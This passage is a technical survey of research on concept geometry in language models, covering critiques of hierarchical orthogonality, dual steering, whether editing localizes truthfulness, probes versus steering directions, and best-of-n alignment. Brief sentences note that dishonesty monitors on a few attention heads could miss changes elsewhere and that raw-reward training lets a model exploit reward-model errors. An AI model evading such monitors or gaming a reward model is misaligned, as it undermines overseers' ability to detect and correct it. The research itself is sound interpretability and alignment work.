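The hierarchy paper won a best paper award at a workshop and was selected for an oral presentation at the ICLR conference. It also drew the most serious objection to the programme so far. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that shouldn't show the pattern. One set consisted of emotions. Another had five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated things each, with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" in the same category. Words for joy landed near zero on the sadness axis, where the critics expected negative values, and the nonsense categories looked as orthogonal as the animal categories did. The nonsense categories also formed neat polytopes, as did the animal categories after the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. The critics conclude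 that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Their explanation begins with whitening, which pushes the token vectors apart. If a model had at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening could make all the tokens exactly orthogonal, and then any hierarchy at all would satisfy the theorem. The critics imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". Give the letters orthogonal vectors of length one, and let the blegg vector be the average of a, b and c. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the step from blegg to lant. (The critics use the sum instead of the average, and with the sum this relation fails. The average is what the theorem about lengths calls for, so their point stands.)

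Gemma-2B represents 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal. But the cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, so we should expect near-orthogonality by default. Polytopes arise by chance even more easily, because almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space forms the corners of one.

In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. He pointed out that the critics had plotted the joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten times the random level. The hierarchy theory predicts a positive value because joy and sadness are both emotions and should share an emotion component.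 The critics still worry about steering, because subtracting the joy vector may not make a text sadder if sadness isn't the opposite of joy in this geometry.

On polytopes, Park said the real prediction is that a category's words gather at its corner, and conceded that in practice they scatter somewhat. One commenter repeated the polytope test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The shapes appeared again, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

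The February 2025 version of the hierarchy paper contains the new controls. In the first, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child moved far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because vectors without any semantic structure would give the same result. The step is the child vector minus the parent vector, so if the two were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be −0.71. The control does show that high dimensions alone don't produce a cosine near zero here.

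The other controls use shuffled vectors:

| Words used to estimate each category | Cosine with Gemma's vectors | Cosine with shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | near 0 | near 0 |
| A separate random 70% for each category | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The first row supports much of the objection. Orthogonality appears even after shuffling, and an appendix to the paper attributes this to the child's words all being among the parent's words, which is essentially the blegg calculation. In the second row, the word lists no longer nest perfectly, and only the real vectors stay orthogonal. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning. It is evidence that a category's words share meaning, because the category's vector comes out much the same whichever of them one uses. But the test on held-out words had already shown this more directly, and once a category's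 words all project to about the same value, orthogonality more or less follows from the theorem. The longer critique doesn't discuss this control.

So orthogonality is weak evidence that the geometry captures meaning, including the near-zero inner products in the LLaMA-2 experiments. This objection doesn't affect the theorems, which assume that suitable vectors exist. The comparison with random pairs for binary concepts also remains valid, because the random pairs went through the same whitening and still didn't align with the concept directions. The objection also doesn't explain the inner products that aren't near zero. In Gemma, sibling categories such as mammal and bird have similar vectors, and the similarity disappears after shuffling.

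*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, calling hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but arguing that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. The paper derives the hierarchy from how often words appear near one another in text. In word2vec vectors, the main axes of variation separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer ones later, and the same pattern appears in large language models.

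### What others have taken from the work

Some researchers build directly on the causal inner product. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adopts the formal definition of a linear representation and the space in which context embeddings and unembedding vectors share one geometry. He objects to defining "animal" as a set of words, because this leaves out the attributes that make something an animal. For him, each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives their intersection. The central theorem hardly needs the causal inner product, since any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes yields a lattice of concepts.

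Nguyen and Leng keep less of the framework. They wanted to handle concepts like truthfulness, which no pair of single words captures, and they noticed that even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, because the words also name neighbouring playing cards. They define a concept as a unit vector in an idealized space and treat the activation differences between contrasting prompts as noisy samples of it. The best estimate is then the sum of the differences, each divided by its length. The causal inner product is one of two ways to measure that length, so it affects only how much weight each pair of prompts gets. Their definition does not include causal separability, so it no longer guarantees that steering one concept leaves others unchanged.

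*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the hierarchy work to names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player, and to a model's intermediate layers. It addresses a question from Park and colleagues using its own framework. Yang and colleagues instead use the original definition, and their cosine equals 1 exactly when a concept is linear under that definition.

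Research on identifiability, or what a model's behaviour determines about its internal vectors, shares the programme's starting point, but the question in *All or None* doesn't require choosing an inner product. Yao and colleagues engage most critically with the programme's mathematics. The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues also examines the formal definitions rather than only citing the work for the general idea that concepts are directions.

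## Can one property of a model's output be changed without disturbing the rest?

Researchers who claim to have found where a model represents something often support the claim by editing the model's internal vectors at that location. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the location is responsible for the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch asked how strongly such an edit supports that conclusion.

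### Edits at random places

They studied truthfulness, starting from inference-time intervention, a steering method from 2023. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method fits a linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads and picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. It then steers each chosen head along the difference between that head's average outputs for true and false answers.

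In Wang and Veitch's initial comparison, editing the 16 probed heads gave far better combined scores for truthfulness and informativeness than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the probe and the edit come from the same data. If a head separates true from false answers poorly, the direction estimated for it is noisy, so an edit might fail because of the poor estimate rather than because it was applied to the wrong head.

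They therefore looked for the best possible edit at each place. Their question set, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. This let them train the model to prefer the true answers, as in ordinary alignment training, while restricting which heads the training could use. In each layer the edit has the form

r′ = r + (a·o) W b.

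Here r is the vector the layer would normally pass on, o is the joined output of all its heads, and W is the matrix the layer already uses to add this output to r. Training finds the direction b, which is zero outside the chosen heads, and the vector a, which sets the strength of the edit for each text.

With these edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as training without any restriction on the heads. So did many of the random sets, which had done badly before. Editing just one head can be enough, since 5 of 24 randomly picked heads matched the unrestricted training when edited alone. None of those 5 had high probe accuracy.

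If five separate heads each control truthfulness equally well, a successful edit at one of them shows that editing that head can change the behaviour, but not that truthfulness is located there. Someone who monitors a few heads for signs of dishonesty could therefore miss a change that starts elsewhere. The probed heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes.

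The experiment covers one behaviour in one small model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behaviour is located. It is less clear how local the edits are. The vector a isn't restricted to the chosen heads, so an edit that changes one head can still draw on all 32 heads in the layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found that tracing where a model stores a fact doesn't tell you which layer to edit to change it.

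### Measuring distance by the output

Park and colleagues ask what else changes when an edit succeeds. They work at the last layer and measure the distance between two context embeddings by how much the predictions differ. Their measure is the KL divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where P and Q are the two next-token distributions. It is zero when the predictions agree, however far apart the vectors are on an ordinary ruler.

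This measure comes with a second set of coordinates. The *dual coordinate* of λ is

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y),

the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In general λ and φ each determine the other, so they describe the same prediction in two ways, but a straight line in one is usually a curve in the other. The point halfway between two λs favours outcomes that are likely under both, because it multiplies their probabilities. The point halfway between two φs comes close to averaging the probabilities. Park and colleagues show this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Halfway in λ from "a black dog" to "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog becomes much more likely than at either end. Halfway in φ, pictures of black dogs and of white dogs both remain likely. A flat geometry would have only one midpoint.

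The distinction explains what is wrong with adding a probe to λ. A probe β acts on a context embedding λ through the product β·λ, just as an unembedding vector γ does, so β and γ are the same kind of vector. The dual coordinate φ is also of this kind, because it is an average of γs. Ordinary steering, λ′ = λ + tβ, therefore adds vectors of two different kinds. *Dual steering* adds the probe to φ instead: φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ.

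Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" (60%), "mother" (10%) or "friend" (30%). Changing only the sex, to odds of 9 to 1 for female, should give 7%, 63% and 30%. We give the words the invented vectors γ(father) = (−1, 1), γ(mother) = (0, 1) and γ(friend) = (0, 0). The logit for "mother" against "father" is then the first coordinate of λ, so β = (1, 0) is a perfect probe.

| | λ | φ | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
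|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1.79, −1.10) | (−0.60, 0.70) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary steering | (2.20, −1.10) | (−0.03, 0.27) | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| Dual steering | (2.20, 0.74) | (−0.07, 0.70) | 7% | 63% | 30% |

Both methods reach the intended odds, but ordinary steering more than doubles the probability of "friend". Dual steering leaves that probability unchanged because adding a multiple of (1, 0) to φ doesn't change its second coordinate, which is the combined probability of "father" and "mother".

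### Why dual steering is optimal

Park and colleagues prove that this holds beyond this example. If a context embedding has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction among all those that give the probe a chosen value, dual steering leads to it (Theorem 3.1).

A further assumption turns this into a statement about off-target change. Suppose that the probability of "mother" is the probability of "female" times the probability of "parent", and likewise for every other counterfactual pair. The KL divergence then splits in two:

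D(P₀ ‖ P) = m · D(concept) + D(everything else),

where m is the original probability of all the words in counterfactual pairs, 0.7 in the example. The probe's value fixes the first term, so whatever minimizes the total also minimizes the second. In the example the first term is 1.10 nats for both methods (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The second is zero for dual steering and 0.40 for ordinary steering. The assumption is strong, since it requires the odds of female against male to be the same for "mother" and "father" as for "aunt" and "uncle". Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in practice, but point out that the two methods differ even without it.

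Computing the new λ takes some care. Since φ is an average of unembedding vectors, it can't leave the region that they enclose. If a model is nearly certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", φ has almost no room to move in the female direction. The algorithm therefore takes many small steps. At each one it computes Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities, and solves

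(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β.

It then moves λ a small step along v and repeats the process. A small change Δ in λ changes φ by about Cov[γ | λ]Δ, so solving this equation gives the right step. The term αI, with α = 0.005 in the experiments, ensures that a solution exists. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one word, this term first spreads the probability out, until words for the target concept have enough for steering to work.

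The method generalizes the group's earlier steering with the causal inner product, which multiplied the probe by the fixed matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹. When λ is zero, every token is equally likely, and the first dual step without the αI term points in the same direction as the earlier method's step. At other values of λ, the new method's matrix depends on the model's current prediction.

### Tests on text and images

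For text, Park and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B with contexts from a large collection of web pages. The concepts were three changes of verb form and English⇒French, with more than 300 word pairs. For MetaCLIP-2, they used pictures instead of tokens, and the concepts included dog⇒cat in photographs and blue⇒red in synthetic images of coloured shapes. Each probe was the difference between two groups of contexts in their average λ or average φ.

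They measured off-target change in three ways, at each level of the target concept's probability:

- the total probability of all the words or images in counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering, where "father" and "mother" count as one outcome;
- the change in how the off-target outcomes rank, with more weight on the likely ones.

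Dual steering did better on all three, with both kinds of probe. In one example, the text ended in "to build and", and the aim was to make the next verb third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering put much of it on "to" along the way. In another, ordinary steering of "a photo of one cat" towards dogs made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result for a while.

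The advantage was smaller when the probe was the average difference in λ. In that case, ordinary steering often kept the first two measures steady, and only the ranking changed much. The comparison also omits fine-tuning, which Park and colleagues name as the stronger competitor, and the earlier method with the fixed matrix.

Park and colleagues also correct the group's earlier king–queen experiments, which tracked logit differences. They point out that constant logit differences don't guarantee constant probabilities. In the table above, ordinary steering keeps the odds of "friend" to "mother" at exactly 3 to 1, but the probability of "friend" rises from 30% to 73% because the probability of "father" falls.

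The method's main limit is its probe, because the theorem assumes that the concept has the same probability wherever the probe has the same value. Park and colleagues found that this doesn't quite hold. At a given probe value, steered vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. Like the group's earlier theorems, the method also applies only where a softmax follows directly.

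### Do probes find the right thing?

Two outside studies from late 2026 are relevant to the assumption of a good probe. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for correctness, bias or safety largely detect which answer the model already prefers. They grouped all the continuations that lead to the same answer into a "basin" and measured its total probability. They trained separate correctness probes on questions where the model preferred the right answer and on questions where it preferred a wrong one, labelling correct answers as correct in both cases. On three multiple-choice tests, the first kind of probe always beat a simple baseline, and the second always fell below it.

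Some of their probes were trained only to predict which of two wrong answers the model preferred. One such probe, for Qwen2.5-7B, still picked the right answer to 78% of school science questions, against 50% for the baseline. Steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers helped whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. The reversal isn't universal, since both kinds of probe for Gemma-3-4B beat the baseline on arithmetic problems.

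Yu and colleagues discuss dual steering but don't test it. Their result suggests that it could fail in a way the theorem can't rule out. Dual steering changes only what the probe measures, so if a probe labelled "correct" really measures the model's preference, dual steering will strengthen that preference and preserve everything else.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions. The range starts with the difference between the average internal vectors of two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. It ends with the same difference corrected for how much the vectors vary within each group, which makes it a better probe. They steered with each direction so that the side effect, measured by KL divergence on unrelated sentences, was the same for all of them.

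In three models from different companies, the best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was never the best direction for steering, which lay closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the plain difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well and directions between them did better, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The separation between probing and steering directions held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

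This supports Park and colleagues' point that a good probe is not automatically a good steering vector, and extends it to the middle layers. It also fits the finding that ordinary steering works best with the average difference in λ. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test Park and colleagues' remedy, because they added every direction in the ordinary way.

Some behaviours also appear to lack a stable direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model and found steering more reliable when the differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. For some behaviours, then, steering is probably unreliable because it assumes a single direction, as dual steering also does.

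### The best of eight answers

The same trade-off arises in alignment training, but over whole responses. Developers want to improve a model's answers in some respect, such as helpfulness, without changing them otherwise. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect judgements of which of two responses is better, use them to fit a *reward model* that scores responses, and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model.

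A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measure its improvement over the original model by the *win rate*, the probability that the returned response beats a fresh one from that model. The win rate is n/(n + 1), because the fresh response has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of n + 1 independent responses. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8, the win rate is 8/9, or 88.9%, and the KL divergence is about 1.20 nats.

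A response's percentile, Q, is the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by nQⁿ⁻¹. With n = 8, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median one becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Multiplying by a constant times e^(cQ) instead gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, where c depends on the KL divergence allowed. The two curves are so similar that best-of-n's win rate is always less than one percentage point below the optimum, with the largest gap at n = 2. At 1.20 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-8, the optimum is about 89.0%, and best-of-8 is within a tenth of a percentage point of it.

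Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-8 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, because each one is very unlikely.

The drawback of best-of-8 is that every answer costs eight drafts. Gui and colleagues therefore train a model to imitate it in one draft, with a method they call BoNBoN. For each prompt they draw eight responses from the original model and keep the best and the worst. One part of the training objective raises the probability of the best response. The other part sets how far apart the two should be. Relative to the original model, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities should rise on average by

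(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18.1 for n = 8. Since theory supplies this number, nobody has to tune it. Both parts are necessary. The first alone learns slowly, while the second alone lets the model make both responses less likely, and in practice this shifted probability towards very long ones.

They tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. It reached high win rates with little change in response length. Two standard methods, DPO and IPO, needed far larger changes to reach similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the length. The estimated KL divergence mostly didn't reflect this difference, so a low value doesn't prove that the rest of the output is undisturbed. They used the same reward model to select the training responses and to determine the winners, so the tests show that BoNBoN does well by that model's scores, but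 people might judge the responses differently. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents another method for training a model to imitate best-of-n.

### What the reward pays for

The published abstract by Gui and colleagues describes best-of-n as essentially RLHF with a transformed reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already asked which transformation to use. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so only differences between rewards have a meaning: σ(r₁ − r₀) is the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Wang and colleagues choose a reference response that is good enough, with reward r_ref, and train on

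u = log σ(r − r_ref),

the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference.

The transformed reward gives little credit for improving a response that is already good. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With the KL penalty at weight one, training on raw rewards would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed rewards would multiply it by only about 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell such responses apart, so training on raw rewards encourages the language model to exploit the reward model's errors.

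The transformation also allows rewards for different qualities to be added. If one response has a 0.9 probability of being helpful enough and a 0.9 probability of being harmless enough, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, their raw rewards add up to the same total. The sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects, which is about 1.8 times as high for the first response. This requires that, for a given response, the judgement of one quality doesn't affect the judgement of the other. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, Wang and colleagues found that the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than raw rewards did at every level of KL divergence.

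Gui and colleagues note that the right transformation depends on the goal. Win rate doesn't measure how large a win is, which is reasonable if only comparisons are available, but not if rewards have a meaningful scale.

No transformation helps if the reward model responds to the wrong property, such as a cheerful tone instead of a helpful answer. *RATE* (David Reber and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of a single property, such as tone, on the reward model's score. Ideally, the responses compared would differ only in tone, as "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. A language model can rewrite a cheerful response as a gloomy one, but it may also correct the spelling, which may raise the reward model's score. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the gloomy version as cheerful again and compares the two rewrites, so that changes such as spelling corrections are present in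 both.

Suppose the original response gets a reward of 5, the gloomy rewrite also gets 5, and the rewrite back to cheerful gets 6. Comparing the original with the gloomy rewrite would suggest that tone has no effect. Comparing the two rewrites, both of which have corrected spelling, gives an effect of 1. RATE averages this difference over many responses. The incidental changes cancel only if they affect the reward about equally in both rewrites, so a rewriter that also made every gloomy version shorter would still distort the estimate.
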